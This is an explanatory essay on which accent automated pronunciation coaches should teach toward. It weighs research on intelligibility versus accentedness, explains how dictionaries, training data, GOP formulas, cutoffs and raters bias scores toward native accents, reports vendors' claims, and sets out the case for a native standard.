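# Which accent should an automated pronunciation coach teach toward?

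## What a pronunciation coach measures and why it needs a target

A pronunciation coach is software that records a language learner speaking and scores or corrects their pronunciation. Some coaches are phone apps that people use alone. Others are part of a language course or speaking test, or are speech services that companies can build into their own products. Their users include school and university students, migrants, people preparing for an exam or interview, and people who work in a second language and are tired of repeating themselves. Linguists call a speaker's first language the L1 and any language learned after it an L2. Most of the research concerns English as the L2, and findings about English sounds and English listeners may not hold for other languages.

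### From recording to feedback

In a typical exercise, the learner reads a sentence aloud from the screen, and the recording goes to a speech recogniser, a system that turns speech into text (also called automatic speech recognition, or ASR). Because the coach already has the text, the recogniser can also line up each stretch of the recording with the phonemes the sentence should contain. A phoneme is a speech sound that can change one word into another. The vowels of "leave" and "live", for example, are separate phonemes of English because swapping them turns one word into the other. The coach then scores how well each stretch of sound fits the expected phoneme, using Goodness of Pronunciation or another method, and combines the results into scores for words and for the whole sentence. The learner may then see a percentage, a word in red, a model recording to imitate or a hint about where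 to put the tongue.

Teachers can also use an ordinary dictation tool as a makeshift pronunciation coach. Chanethom and Henderson (2023), in *Alignment in ASR and L1 Listeners' Recognition of L2 Learner Speech*, describe a course in which French food-science students read English words and sentences into a free website, dictation.io, which typed out whatever it recognised. The word list included pairs such as "sheep" and "ship", so a wrong vowel could show up as a wrong word. The teacher then explained the mismatches by email. This explanation matters because a dictation tool gives only what language teachers call binary feedback, which shows whether a word came out right but not how to correct it.

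Suppose a learner means "I think they want to leave here" but says "I tink they want to live here". Two words depart from the textbook pronunciation. "Tink" is harmless because no other common English word sounds similar and would fit there, so a listener recognizes "think" at once. Many native speakers of Irish English also use a similar *t*-like sound. "Live" reverses the meaning but still leaves a normal English sentence, so a listener has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

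Engineers usually grade a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of words that the recogniser wrongly substitutes, inserts or deletes, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose that the recogniser types "I think they want to live here", and take the sentence that the learner meant as the correct text. There is one substitution in seven words:

WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words spoken = (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 7 ≈ 14%

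If the recogniser also typed "drink" for "tink", the rate would double to 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%. WER gives every word the same weight, however much the mistake affects the message. It can also understate a learner's errors. Some recognisers rely heavily on which words usually occur together, and one of these might type "leave" even though the learner said "live". WER would then be zero, and the learner would get no warning.

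### Why no score exists without a reference

A pronunciation coach can measure durations, frequencies and loudness in a recording, but it can't judge a vowel too short or a consonant wrong until somebody has decided what the sound should have been. The same sound can be right or wrong depending on that decision. The *t* in "tink" is an error in General American but ordinary in Irish English, and it is acceptable if the test is whether a listener understands the word. The vowel in "live" is an error by all three standards.

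The French students faced this problem before they spoke, because the dictation site required them to select a variety of English first. Chanethom and Henderson liked this requirement because it made the students aware that English has more than one variety. A coach that doesn't ask learners to choose still has a target, which is the way of speaking that scores highest, whether or not the coach's makers chose it deliberately.

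There are four serious candidates for the target. A coach can teach toward a native standard accent, meaning a prestigious native variety that serves as a teaching model, such as General American or standard southern British English. It can teach toward speech that people understand easily, and leave alone any traces of an accent that do not interfere with understanding. It can fit the target to the people a particular learner will talk to, such as patients in Cork or engineers in Seoul who also speak English as an L2. Or it can let the learner pick the target and score against that.

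### Intelligibility, comprehensibility and accentedness

Comparing these candidates requires distinguishing three things that people tend to group together as "good pronunciation". Intelligibility is how much of a speaker's speech a listener understands. Researchers usually measure it by having listeners write down what they heard and counting the correct words. Comprehensibility is how easy or hard a listener finds the speaker to understand, and accentedness is how different the speech sounds from the accent the listener expects. Researchers measure both by asking listeners for ratings, often on a nine-point scale. In the 1995 experiment described below, 1 was the best score. *What Characterizes Comprehensible and Native-like Pronunciation Among English-as-a-Second-Language Speakers?* (Saito, 2021) describes a convention in which 9 is the best.

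The example sentence shows how the three measures can differ. A listener who writes "I think they want to live here" has six of the seven intended words, an intelligibility score of 86%. The same listener may well rate the sentence extremely easy to understand, despite having misunderstood it. The accentedness of "tink" depends on who is listening, since a listener in Toronto is more likely to notice it than one in Dublin. Accentedness needs a reference just as a coach's score does, but the reference is in the listener's head. Saito defines accentedness more narrowly, as closeness to the sound patterns of native speakers, but this definition doesn't specify which native speakers.

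### The 1995 experiment

The three-way distinction gained its standing from an experiment by two applied linguists, Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing. *The Evolution of Pronunciation Teaching and Research* (Levis, Derwing and Munro, 2022) reprints a shortened version of the study with a commentary and some new analyses. Munro and Derwing recorded two native speakers of Canadian English and ten native speakers of Mandarin, all of the latter graduate students at the University of Alberta who had learned English after puberty. The Mandarin speakers were proficient in English, and the researchers judged their accents moderate to heavy. Each speaker described a cartoon story about two men on a deer hunt. The researchers cut three excerpts from the first thirty seconds of each description, which gave 36 utterances averaging about eleven words.

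Eighteen native English speakers, students of linguistics or language teaching, then heard each utterance once, wrote it down word for word, and rated how hard it was to understand, from 1 (extremely easy) to 9 (impossible). Four days later they heard the same utterances again and rated the foreign accent, from 1 (none) to 9 (very strong).

The Mandarin speakers were highly intelligible, and 53% of the transcriptions of their speech were perfect. Comprehensibility ratings were also favorable, with 64% of them at 1, 2 or 3. Accent ratings were less favorable and spread fairly evenly from 2 to 8.

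The study is famous for its accent ratings of utterances that listeners had understood word for word. For the perfectly transcribed utterances, each point on the accent scale from 3 to 7 drew between 10% and 15% of the ratings, so at least half of the ratings fell in that middle range. The spread looked much the same for utterances with transcription errors, so catching every word made little visible difference to how strong an accent a listener reported. It made a clear difference to comprehensibility ratings. Nearly a third of the perfectly transcribed utterances got the best possible rating, compared with about a tenth of the others. All eighteen listeners transcribed five of the utterances perfectly. All five came from Mandarin speakers, and no listener rated any of them as free of a foreign accent.

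For each listener, Munro and Derwing also computed how strongly the measures correlated across the Mandarin speakers' utterances. They left out the first utterance the listeners heard because its score was unusually low.

| Pair of measures | Listeners with a significant correlation (of 18) | Range of those correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility and accentedness | 17 | 0.41 to 0.82 |
| Comprehensibility and intelligibility | 15 | −0.44 to −0.90 |
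| Accentedness and intelligibility | 5 | −0.37 to −0.48 |

The minus signs arise because a high rating meant difficult or heavily accented speech, while a high transcription score meant success.

The researchers also counted phonemic errors, where the speaker dropped or added a sound or replaced one with a different English phoneme, and phonetic errors, where the intended phoneme was recognisable but sounded non-native. The number of phonetic errors correlated with accent ratings for 13 listeners, with comprehensibility ratings for two, and with transcription scores for none. The number of phonemic errors correlated with accent ratings for 14 listeners, comprehensibility ratings for eight, and transcription scores for five. This evidence suggests that a coach that marks learners down for slightly foreign versions of the right sound is measuring accentedness. Counting only phonemic errors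 would be an improvement, but it would not settle the example sentence, where "tink" and "live" each count as one phonemic error.

The experiment showed that the overall strength of an accent is a poor guide to whether listeners miss words. People sometimes draw a broader conclusion, but Munro and Derwing warn against inferring that accented speech is always intelligible, and some features of an accent do make listeners miss words. Each correlation rested on 29 utterances, too few for a weak relationship to reach significance, and most of the transcriptions were so accurate that there was little misunderstanding for an accent to explain. In a reanalysis they call exploratory, Munro and Derwing pooled the listeners from the old data and found that accent did predict transcription errors. Each extra point on the accent scale multiplied the odds of an imperfect transcription by about 1.25, compared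 with 1.75 for each extra point of difficulty on the comprehensibility scale. Accent added nothing once comprehensibility was in the model.

The order of the tasks may have exaggerated the contrast somewhat. Listeners rated comprehensibility just after trying to transcribe the utterance, when they knew how well they had done, but rated accent days later.

### Later tests with other speakers

Huensch and Nagle (2022), in *Revisiting the moderating effect of speaker proficiency on the relationships among intelligibility*, applied the design of the experiment with ten Mandarin speakers to a larger group learning Spanish. They recorded 42 English-speaking students, from near-beginners to advanced learners, talking about a place they had visited or wanted to visit. Eighty native Spanish speakers from five countries transcribed and rated the recordings online. On average, the listeners transcribed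 91% of the words correctly, although they rated the speakers as strongly accented. An utterance rated one standard deviation easier to understand had twice the odds of a perfect transcription. For accentedness, the odds ratio was 1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship. An earlier study by the same researchers, in which different listeners heard the same students tell the deer-hunting story, produced almost identical numbers. Accent and intelligibility are therefore separable in Spanish as well as English, and for speakers of more than one L1.

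A replication with ten Emirati Arabic speakers of English is harder to interpret. *Accentedness, comprehensibility and intelligibility of L2 speech*, a master's thesis by Pease (2016), found practically no correlation between accentedness and intelligibility (0.007). But the listeners could replay each utterance as often as they liked and transcribed 98.8% of the words correctly, so there were hardly any errors that could correlate with accent. Of the 73 errors, 56 involved names or oddly chosen words, which listeners cannot easily guess from the rest of the sentence. When Pease modelled pronunciation together with grammar and vocabulary, accent did affect intelligibility, through its interaction with the other two. This finding seems right, though limited, and it fits the example, where listeners can work out what "tink" means from the rest of the sentence but may misunderstand "live" because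 either verb would make sense there.

Comprehensibility and accentedness are less clearly separate. In a 1997 study by Derwing and Munro that included a transcription task, the average correlation between the two ratings was 0.45. Huensch and Nagle compare this with two later studies in which listeners only gave ratings, where the correlations were 0.89 and 0.92. They suggest that transcribing may change how people rate, and leave the question to future experiments. If people who only rate speech rank it nearly the same way for "easy to understand" and "unaccented", a coach trained on their comprehensibility scores could end up rewarding a native-like accent.

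## How a pronunciation score comes to favour one accent

Human ratings are only one way a coach can come to favour an accent. People also choose the pronunciation dictionary that supplies the expected phonemes, the speech used to train the software, the cutoff beyond which a sound counts as wrong, and the voice the learner imitates. Each choice can favour one accent, even if nobody intended it.

### The dictionary

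A pronunciation dictionary lists the phonemes in each word in order, and that sequence is the word's canonical pronunciation. "Here" ends with an *r* in General American but not in standard southern British English. A learner who leaves out that *r* in "I think they want to leave here" has dropped a phoneme according to an American dictionary but made no mistake according to a British one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem in *speechocean762*, their free collection of 5,000 English utterances read aloud by 250 Mandarin speakers, half of them children. Most Chinese students learn in middle school to say "fast" with the vowel of "father", but some use the American vowel, as in "cat". If the reference holds only the first version, the American vowel gets a low score even though it is correct. The researchers therefore showed five experts several canonical pronunciations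 of such words and had them vote for the one closest to what the learner had said. This keeps learners who mix British and American English from losing points, but only if the variant they use is on the list. "Tink" is not in the usual American or British dictionaries, so it would presumably still get a low score.

Some companies let their customers change the reference. Speechace, which sells pronunciation scoring to app makers, describes a dialect setting in its *Score Text* documentation, with American and British options for English. The documentation also describes a markup that lets app makers replace the dictionary's phonemes with their own. An app for nurses moving to Cork could use the markup to make "tink" the expected pronunciation of "think". But a marked-up word has only one phoneme sequence, so a nurse who used the textbook *th* would then lose points. Microsoft's *Reading Coach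 language settings* list 14 English dialects, including American, Australian and Canadian.

Outside language teaching, researchers measure accent by how far speech departs from dictionary pronunciations. Huang, Foley and colleagues (2025) transcribed read speech from American and British speakers, computed how far the phonemes departed from those pronunciations, and treated the difference as accent strength. A coach that makes the same comparison and labels the result "accuracy" is partly measuring accent strength.

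### The speech that trains the model

The acoustic model is the part of a speech recogniser that estimates how well a stretch of sound fits each phoneme. It learns what a phoneme sounds like from recordings, so the speakers in those recordings help define the target pronunciation.

Witt and Young (2000) introduced the best-known pronunciation score in *Phone-level pronunciation scoring and assessment for interactive language learning*. They wanted to measure how close learners came to native speech, so they trained their model on native speakers of British English. Learners' voices can differ acoustically from native voices on the same sound, which can cause recognition errors. To reduce those errors, Witt and Young adapted the model to each learner with one overall adjustment, kept coarse so that the model would not also adapt to the learner's mispronunciations.

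Pronunciation systems are still commonly trained on native speech. Zhang and colleagues used it to train the baseline system for their collection, as did Zhao, Sonsaat and colleagues (2018) in *L2-ARCTIC*, with 960 hours of recordings. In its transparency note, as it stood in July 2025, Microsoft reports training its Pronunciation Assessment service on more than 100,000 hours of native speech. Microsoft states that the score represents only similarity to the native speakers in the training data. The service's fluency score also uses native speakers' pauses between words as its reference.

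A Microsoft blog post describes the 100,000 hours as covering different accents, regions and ages. The recordings can have this range and still come only from native speakers, since native speakers come from Glasgow and Lagos as well as Chicago. The accent the score favours then depends on how much of the data comes from each group. If most of the hours are American, the system may still mark an Irish *t* in "think" as an error, even if the data include some Irish speakers.

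An obvious remedy is to add accented speech to the training data, but its effect depends on the labels. Suppose developers add thousands of recordings of people who say "tink" for "think" and label the first sound *th* because the dictionary does. The model learns that a *t*-like sound is one way of producing *th*, and "tink" starts to score well. If many of the same speakers say "live" for "leave", dictionary labels teach the model to accept that too. It comes to accept whatever is common in the data, whether or not it confuses listeners. If the developers instead label each sound as the speaker produced it, the model keeps the sounds separate and both pronunciations score badly again.

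### Fitting the phonemes to the recording

Most systems line up the recording with the canonical phonemes by forced alignment, which gives every phoneme a start and an end, even if the speaker didn't pronounce it. If an American dictionary lists a final *r* for "here" and the learner leaves it out, as a Londoner would, the aligner still has to assign the *r* a slice of the neighbouring vowel or of the silence after it. The coach then scores that slice as a bad *r*.

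Misplaced boundaries can hide errors too. *Enhancing GOP in CTC-Based Mispronunciation Detection with Phonological Knowledge* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) points out that forced alignment is unreliable on non-native speech because the sounds vary so much. Cao, Fan and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that considers all possible alignments of a phoneme instead of just one.

The version that Parikh and colleagues tested first computes how well the canonical phoneme sequence fits the recording. It then replaces or removes one phoneme at a time and checks whether the altered sequence fits better. If it does, the original phoneme was probably missing or mispronounced. On the Mandarin speakers' recordings, the best alignment-free version's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with the experts' phoneme scores, compared with about 0.30 for forced alignment.

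This is a real improvement, particularly for dropped sounds, but the software still scores speakers against the same accent. The Londoner's recording of "here" would fit better with the *r* removed from the expected pronunciation, so the software would report a missing *r*, with better evidence than before.

### The Goodness of Pronunciation formula

Witt and Young's score, Goodness of Pronunciation (GOP), compares how well the sound fits the expected phoneme with how well it fits the best-fitting phoneme of all:

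GOP(p) = | ln [ P(O | p) ÷ max P(O | q) ] | ÷ N

Here *p* is the expected phoneme and *O* is the stretch of recording aligned with it. P(O | p) is the likelihood of *O* if the speaker was saying *p*, and the maximum runs over every phoneme *q* in the model, including *p* itself. *N* is the number of short time slices, or frames, in *O*. Dividing by *N* keeps long sounds from getting larger scores just because they are long.

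Witt and Young derived this score from the probability that the speaker said *p*, given the sound. They assumed that all phonemes are equally likely beforehand and kept only the largest term in a sum over the alternatives. A score of zero means that no other phoneme fits better. The score is an absolute value, so higher scores are worse. Many later versions leave out the absolute value, which makes lower scores worse.

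Take the learner who says "I tink they want to live here", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the acoustic model produces these probabilities in every frame:

| Word | Expected phoneme | Probability | Strongest rival | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "think", said as "tink" | *th* | 0.10 | *t* | 0.80 |
| "leave", said as "live" | vowel of "leave" | 0.10 | vowel of "live" | 0.80 |

The other phonemes share the remaining 0.10. With all phonemes equally likely beforehand, the ratio of these probabilities is also the ratio of the likelihoods, and for both words it gives

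ln(0.10 ÷ 0.80) = ln 0.125 ≈ −2.08

Witt and Young's GOP is therefore 2.08 for both the harmless error and the one that reverses the message. The formula has no term for what the word means, whether another word sounds similar, or whether the rest of the sentence would make the intended word clear. In practice the two scores would rarely match exactly, but any difference would reflect acoustics, not the harm each error does.

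Neural networks have replaced the older acoustic models, and the formulas have changed with them. One common version averages the log probability of the expected phoneme over the frames:

GOP(p) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ ln P(p | frame t)

This gives ln 0.10, or about −2.30, for both words. Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Logit-Based GOP Scores for Mispronunciation Detection*, tested alternatives that use logits, the raw outputs of a network before it converts them to probabilities. One of these is the average margin between the expected phoneme and its strongest rival:

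GOP(p) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [ logit of p − highest logit of any other phoneme ]

With the standard conversion to probabilities, the difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. The margin for both words is therefore ln(0.10 ÷ 0.80), or −2.08 again. In this example, a formula from 2025 gives the same number as the one from 2000, apart from the sign.

The margin did best on most measures with recordings of Dutch schoolchildren. It did worst on the Mandarin speakers' recordings, where only 9% of the sounds it flagged were ones the experts had marked as mispronounced. The rest were false alarms, sounds that a coach marks as wrong although they are acceptable under the chosen standard. The maximum logit, which takes the network's strongest response to the expected phoneme anywhere in the stretch, tracked the experts' scores best. It still flagged some vowels far more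 often than the experts did, including the weak vowel at the start of "about". Parikh and colleagues suggest that the method may be treating slight variations in articulation as errors. A learner with a noticeable accent would produce many such variations.

### Looking for particular errors

GOP can show that a sound fits badly without showing what the learner said instead. Witt and Young addressed this by adding likely errors to the recogniser's list of options, an approach that researchers now call an extended recognition network. For Spanish speakers, for example, the network allowed *f* or *s* in place of English *th*, in both English and Spanish versions. If the recogniser preferred one of the errors, the system added a penalty:

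penalty = K × | ln(1 − P(error)) |

*K* sets the weight of the penalty. If the error has a probability of 0.80 and *K* is 1, the penalty is about 1.61, which raises the score from 2.08 to 3.69. "Tink" and "live" tie again, as long as both errors are in the network.

For the three Spanish speakers in the study, combining these networks with cutoffs tuned to human judges raised the correlation between the system's pattern of rejected phonemes and a judge's from 0.71 to 0.78. The average correlation between two human judges was also 0.78. Such networks can also make feedback more useful, because the coach can identify which sound to name.

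Whoever writes the list also decides which deviations the coach will look for. Parikh and colleagues used a handmade list of plausible confusions to speed up their alignment-free method. Checking every possible replacement in "Would you like wine" takes about 390 calculations with 39 phonemes, and limiting the check to three confusions per phoneme cuts this to about 40. In their example, the listed alternatives to the *th* of "think" are *f* and the *th* of "this". If the coach checks only those, it might accept the *t* in "tink" because *t* isn't listed. A developer could do this deliberately, leaving harmless substitutions off the list and keeping harmful ones on.

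Newer systems can work without the list. Developers take a large network that has learned from unlabelled speech, fine-tune it to output the phonemes it detects, and compare the output with the canonical pronunciation. For the example sentence, such an end-to-end system would ideally output *t* where *th* was expected and the short vowel where the long one was expected, and report two errors. Developers can also train a network on recordings in which people have marked the errors, but such recordings are expensive to produce, and the network learns the annotators' idea of an error along with the sounds.

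### What the human raters marked

Witt and Young's judges were six trained phoneticians, all native speakers of British English. They marked every sound that the learners had replaced, added or dropped relative to a dictionary-based transcription. On 20 sentences that all six marked, they rejected 18% of the sounds on average, but one judge rejected 25% and another 13%. So even when judges share a profession and a national variety of English, one can reject nearly twice as many sounds as another.

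For speechocean762, five experts independently scored each recording on a scale they had designed together. Zhang and colleagues do not give the experts' first languages or say which accent the experts had in mind, apart from the vote on canonical pronunciations. An expert gave a phoneme 2 points if it was correct, 1 if it had a heavy accent, and 0 if it was wrong or missing. A word got 10 if it was entirely correct, but only 7 to 9 if most of its phonemes were correct and the accent was heavy.

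A heavy accent alone therefore loses points, even when every phoneme is recognisable. A mild accent apparently doesn't. Applied to the running example, the scale gives these results:

| Pronunciation | Phoneme score (0 to 2) | Word score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| "think" with a heavily accented *th* | 1 | 7 to 9 |
| "tink" for "think" | 0 | 4 to 6 |
| "live" for "leave" | 0 | 2 to 3 |

The two errors do get different word scores, partly for the good reason that the lowest bands include words that turn into some other word. But the number of phonemes in each word would have separated them anyway. A word's score drops to 2 or 3 if more than 30% of its phonemes are wrong. "Leave" has three phonemes, so one error is 33%, while "think" has four, so one error is 25%. At the phoneme level, which most research systems use for training and testing, the two errors are equal.

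The sentence scale comes closer to measuring intelligibility. A sentence with many mispronunciations gets 5 or 6 if it is still understandable, and 0 to 2 if nobody could understand it. But the top band requires excellent pronunciation with no obvious mispronunciation, so a speaker can be understood and still get only a middling score.

The experts marked only 3,401 of roughly 91,000 phonemes as mispronounced, or under 4%. To get enough bad examples for training, Zhang and colleagues reused well-pronounced sounds as poor examples of other phonemes. They give the example of a good "cat" vowel used as a bad "father" vowel, which is the difference between the American and British pronunciations of "fast". The vote on canonical pronunciations limits this problem, but a coach that reused the trained scorer with a British-only dictionary would penalise the American vowel.

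Zhao and colleagues' L2-ARCTIC collection explicitly uses American English as its reference. It began with ten speakers whose L1s were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish or Arabic. Three PhD students in applied linguistics at Iowa State University, all experienced transcribers, marked the errors. The current version has 24 speakers, including four whose L1 is Vietnamese, and 14,098 marked substitutions in 3,599 utterances. According to the documentation from Texas A&M, which hosts the collection, annotators were to leave a correct phoneme's label alone and otherwise record what the speaker should have said and what the annotator heard. They added an asterisk if the sound deviated from standard American English.

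The annotators gave no points and did not mark severity, so "tink" for "think" gets the same kind of tag as "live" for "leave". The labels also treat some features of established English accents as errors by definition. A missing *r* in "car" or "farm" counts as a deletion, although southern British speakers routinely drop it. The *t* for *th* was among the Hindi speakers' five most frequent substitutions, yet Zhao and colleagues themselves describe educated Indian English as a stable variety of the language.

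Some tags also cover foreign-sounding versions of the right phoneme. One of the Arabic speakers' most frequent substitutions was an *r* outside the American set of sounds, presumably something like a tapped or rolled *r*. Munro and Derwing would probably have counted many of these pronunciations as phonetic errors. In the 1995 experiment, the number of phonetic errors did not correlate with any listener's transcription scores. A detector trained on these tags still learns to correct these pronunciations.

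The datasets can still suit the purposes they were built for. Zhao and colleagues wanted to support accent conversion as well as error detection, and an American reference is sensible for that. But a developer is wrong to report high agreement with the labels as proof that a coach helps people to be understood. If the raters penalised an accent, a coach that agrees with them more will reproduce that penalty more closely.

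### Where the coach draws the line

Someone has to set a cutoff to turn a continuous score into a correction. With the invented numbers above, a GOP cutoff of 2.0 marks both "tink" and "live" as wrong, and a cutoff of 2.5 accepts both. No single cutoff rejects "live" and accepts "tink".

Separate cutoffs for each phoneme can make a pronunciation score favour one accent. Witt and Young set one group of cutoffs from the average and spread of each phoneme's scores in native speech, and another from how often human judges had rejected the phoneme. The judge-based cutoffs worked better, as measured by agreement with the judges. A coach designer who wanted learners to be understood could instead use research on functional load, which is how much a language relies on a sound contrast to tell words apart, and be lenient on *th* but strict on the vowel of "leave". Even then, a lenient cutoff for *th*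 would accept "tin" for "thin" as readily as "tink" for "think".

The best cutoff varies with the judges' tolerance. A GOP cutoff of 7 best matched the marks for the two learners whose recordings went to a particularly lenient judge, while the best value for the other eight was between 4 and 5. Parikh and colleagues likewise picked the cutoff that agreed best with the labels. Microsoft lets app makers choose the cutoff and suggests being stricter with adults than with children.

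ELSA, a popular English-speaking app, shows a word in green if it scores at least 80% and in red if it scores below 40%, according to its *How to Understand Your Scores and Feedback*. Speechace passes a word that scores at least 70 out of 100, according to its *Interpreting API Response*. Its top band, from 90, is for words that are "native or native-like", and the band below, from 80 to 90, is for words that are "clearly intelligible". A learner who is easy to understand can therefore still gain ten points by sounding more native.

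A lenient cutoff can pass a word with the wrong vowel, as one of Speechace's own sample results shows. The text includes "Last year I read Anna Karenina", where "read" should rhyme with "red". The software gave the speaker's vowel 55 out of 100 and identified it as closest to the vowel of "reed", which would make the verb present tense. The word still passed with 85, the average of its three phoneme scores, because the other two were almost perfect. If the wrong sound also scored 55 in other words, "live" for "leave" would get about 85 and "tink" for "think" about 89, and both would be green. Strict scoring penalises harmless accents, but relaxing the cutoff does not make the score a measure of intelligibility, because the worst misunderstandings often come from one wrong phoneme.

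### What companies say the score means

ELSA describes its target in different ways. In an FAQ updated in early 2026, it defines a "nativeness score" as closeness to native English speakers, but says learners need not aim for 100%. Its page on scores and colours also calls the percentage for each practised word a measure of nativeness. But ELSA's *Evidence-based AI technology for measurable English speaking improvement* promises clear English instead of perfect accents, and says the company's speech engine focuses on intelligibility and important contrasts without penalising harmless accent traits.

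These statements could be compatible. The second comes from a passage about speech recognition, and a recogniser can correctly identify words spoken in a Vietnamese accent even if a separate scorer then gives the accent a low score. Training on millions of non-native recordings, which ELSA also reports, would improve recognition without necessarily changing the scoring. But a learner practising single words sees the nativeness score, so that score is the target the coach teaches toward.

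ELSA's history supports this. The app's full name was "ELSA Speak – Accent Reduction" when Becker and Edalatishams reviewed it in *ELSA Speak* (2019). In a post on a Harvard site, *ELSA boosts your confidence in speaking English*, a student writes that the founders used American English as their benchmark because they could collect the most data for it. If this secondhand account is right, the founders chose the accent for convenience.

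BoldVoice is more consistent, because it sells itself as an American accent training app and measures accent. Its *How AI Hears Accents* describes a network that the company trained on 25,000 hours of English speech to identify speakers' self-reported accents. BoldVoice's *Accents in Latent Spaces* represents each recording as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, then uses regression to find the directions that correlate best with human ratings of accent strength. The levels, from Beginner to Native, reflect distance from a recording by Eliza, the company's American accent coach.

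BoldVoice says the full space also contains information about intelligibility, but for this measure it kept only what related to accent strength. This is a reasonable way to measure accentedness, and a learner who wants an American accent may find it useful. But a learner who wants to be understood by colleagues in Seoul would be paying for progress toward Eliza's accent.

Companies also report how well their scores agree with human raters. ELSA reports 93.88% agreement with experts to within one level of the CEFR, the European scale of language proficiency. The scale has six main levels, so if the experts place a learner at B1, any score from A2 to B2 counts as a match. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Pronunciation Assessment* reports a correlation above 0.5 with human judges and calls this high, although a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation in the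 judges' scores unexplained. Readers can't tell from either figure what the judges were rewarding. Duolingo says that it built its own scoring model around intelligibility and trained it on thousands of human-rated responses. This at least changes the right thing, which is what the model is trained to reward.

### The voice the learner copies

A model recording can steer learners toward one accent even if the score accepts others. Learners who hear one voice after every mistake will tend to imitate all of it, including features that the coach never scores. Speechace's *Overview* suggests an exercise in which students repeat recordings and try to match the rhythm and intonation of native speakers. *SpeechAce*, a small iPhone app on the App Store, offers "correct General American English pronunciation" in a male and a female voice.

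Accent conversion goes further by creating what Zhao and colleagues call a "golden speaker", a synthetic voice that sounds like the learner but has a native accent. They cite earlier studies suggesting that imitating one can help. BoldVoice demonstrates the idea with Victor, an intern with a Chinese accent. The company converted his recording to Eliza's accent, and after he imitated the result for about ten minutes, his score on the accent-strength measure had moved to the border between Intermediate and Advanced. The demonstration covers one person and one passage, and the company that supplied the voice scored him right after practice.

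The method does not inherently favour American accents. It could give a learner in Madrid a version of their own voice with an Irish accent, or one that keeps their Spanish accent and corrects only the vowel in "leave". The second version would be an interesting model voice for a coach that aims at intelligibility.

### Scoring by audio language models

An audio language model takes a recording and written instructions, and answers in text. A developer can ask it for a pronunciation score without supplying a dictionary, an alignment or a GOP formula. Unlike GOP, such a model could in principle take the rest of the sentence into account.

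A scoring model can favour one accent even without a pronunciation dictionary. If developers fine-tune a model on speechocean762, it learns a scale that gives a heavily accented phoneme half the points. If they ask an untuned model to rate pronunciation from 0 to 100 without further instructions, it has to use a standard from its training. The most likely default is some native standard, because English teaching materials and rating scales have long ranked native speech, often American or British, highest. This is an inference, and the default could vary between models or change with an update.

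A developer can easily name the target in the instructions, for example by asking how much effort a nurse in Cork would need to understand the recording. The model may then write a sensible explanation about intelligibility while its scores still follow accent, so the explanation is weak evidence that the instruction worked. A better check is to score American, Irish, Indian and southern British speakers reading the same sentences, using recordings that the intended listeners transcribe equally well. If the Americans score higher when the request names no standard, the model favours American accents by default. If they still score higher when the request asks only about being understood, the instruction has not removed the bias. Adding recordings of "tink" and "live" would also test whether the model can tell a harmless error from a harmful one.

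## The case for a native standard accent

Automated coaches often favour a native standard accent simply because of the dictionaries and recordings that were available to their developers. The case for choosing one deliberately is stronger than critics sometimes allow.

One practical argument for a native standard is that General American and standard southern British English already have detailed pronunciation dictionaries, large collections of recordings and decades of teaching materials. A developer can look up how "leave" should sound, and a learner who says it the same way twice gets the same verdict. A target based on what listeners understand is less consistent, because a nurse in Cork and an engineer in Seoul may not find the same recording easy to understand. A dictionary doesn't remove all disagreement, as the uneven marking by Witt and Young's phoneticians showed.

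Teachers, examiners and employers recognise a native standard accent, and many of them reward it. Many learners also ask for it, and a teacher who refuses to teach it, or a company that leaves it out of an app, is deciding for them what they should want.

### Guo's equity argument

In *From Sociolinguistic Theory to Pedagogical Practice*, Guo (2026) asks why academic criticism of native models has had so little effect in China, where two decades of surveys have mostly found that learners prefer native models. Some of the critics are scholars of World Englishes, who treat varieties such as Indian and Singaporean English as legitimate in their own right. Others study English as a lingua franca, meaning English between people with different first languages, and want teaching to aim at mutual understanding. Both groups often blame learners' preferences on ideology, the belief that proper English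 belongs to native speakers. Guo thinks this is partly right but misses the practical reasons.

One argument for a native standard accent is that teachers have no equally stable alternative. Researchers disagree on whether to call the variety of English spoken in China "China English" or "Chinese English", and a linguist who preferred the first name in 2009 argued for the second in 2024. People easily confuse the two names, and few surveys report whether respondents distinguished the variety from "Chinglish", a stigmatised blend of Chinese and English. A developer building a coach for this variety would have no agreed dictionary to use. English as a lingua franca is even harder to turn into a target, because its theorists describe it as something speakers negotiate anew in each conversation.

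Critics of native models also point out that non-native users of English now outnumber native speakers. Guo replies that these users form scattered networks with different interests, and that standards spread through schools, exams, publishing and the media, not through the number of speakers alone.

The equity argument starts from the role of English in China. Mandarin is the national common language, so Chinese speakers rarely need English to talk to one another. Most students learn English to pass exams, get into university and find jobs. Some kinds of English also command much higher prices than others in the teaching market. Guo cites research on online schools that marketed North American teachers as ideal models and Filipino teachers as a cheaper option. In another study, applicants for teaching jobs who falsely claimed to come from a native English-speaking country reportedly succeeded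 93% of the time.

If state schools in such a market dropped native models, wealthy families would still pay for tutors with prestigious accents, because those accents would still be rewarded. Students whose families couldn't pay would learn a kind of English that fewer institutions recognise. Guo therefore suggests that stable, recognisable pronunciation targets may be "practical conditions of equity". Guo also thinks it is a mistake to call students' ambitions false consciousness, because the students are responding sensibly to the incentives they face.

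Cheap software strengthens this argument, since an app that teaches General American costs far less than a private tutor from Chicago. The argument is weaker in linking accent to reward. Guo acknowledges that written exams dominate selection in Chinese schools and mostly test reading, writing and grammar, which gives students a strong reason to learn standard grammar but little reason to learn an American *r*. The 93% figure concerns where applicants said they came from, not how they sounded. Guo also describes a market in which Chinese teachers rank below native speakers regardless of skill, partly because customers associate native English with whiteness, so a Chinese teacher who mastered General American might still lose the job.

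Job interviews and speaking tests may reward an accent more directly. Guo cites students who wanted to sound native for test scores, jobs and graduate admission, but these are expectations, and the students could be wrong about the size of the reward. Guo also acknowledges choosing the literature by judgement rather than by systematic search. The review makes a good argument for keeping a recognised target available, but it doesn't measure how much a poorer student gains from one.

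### Quirk's common standard

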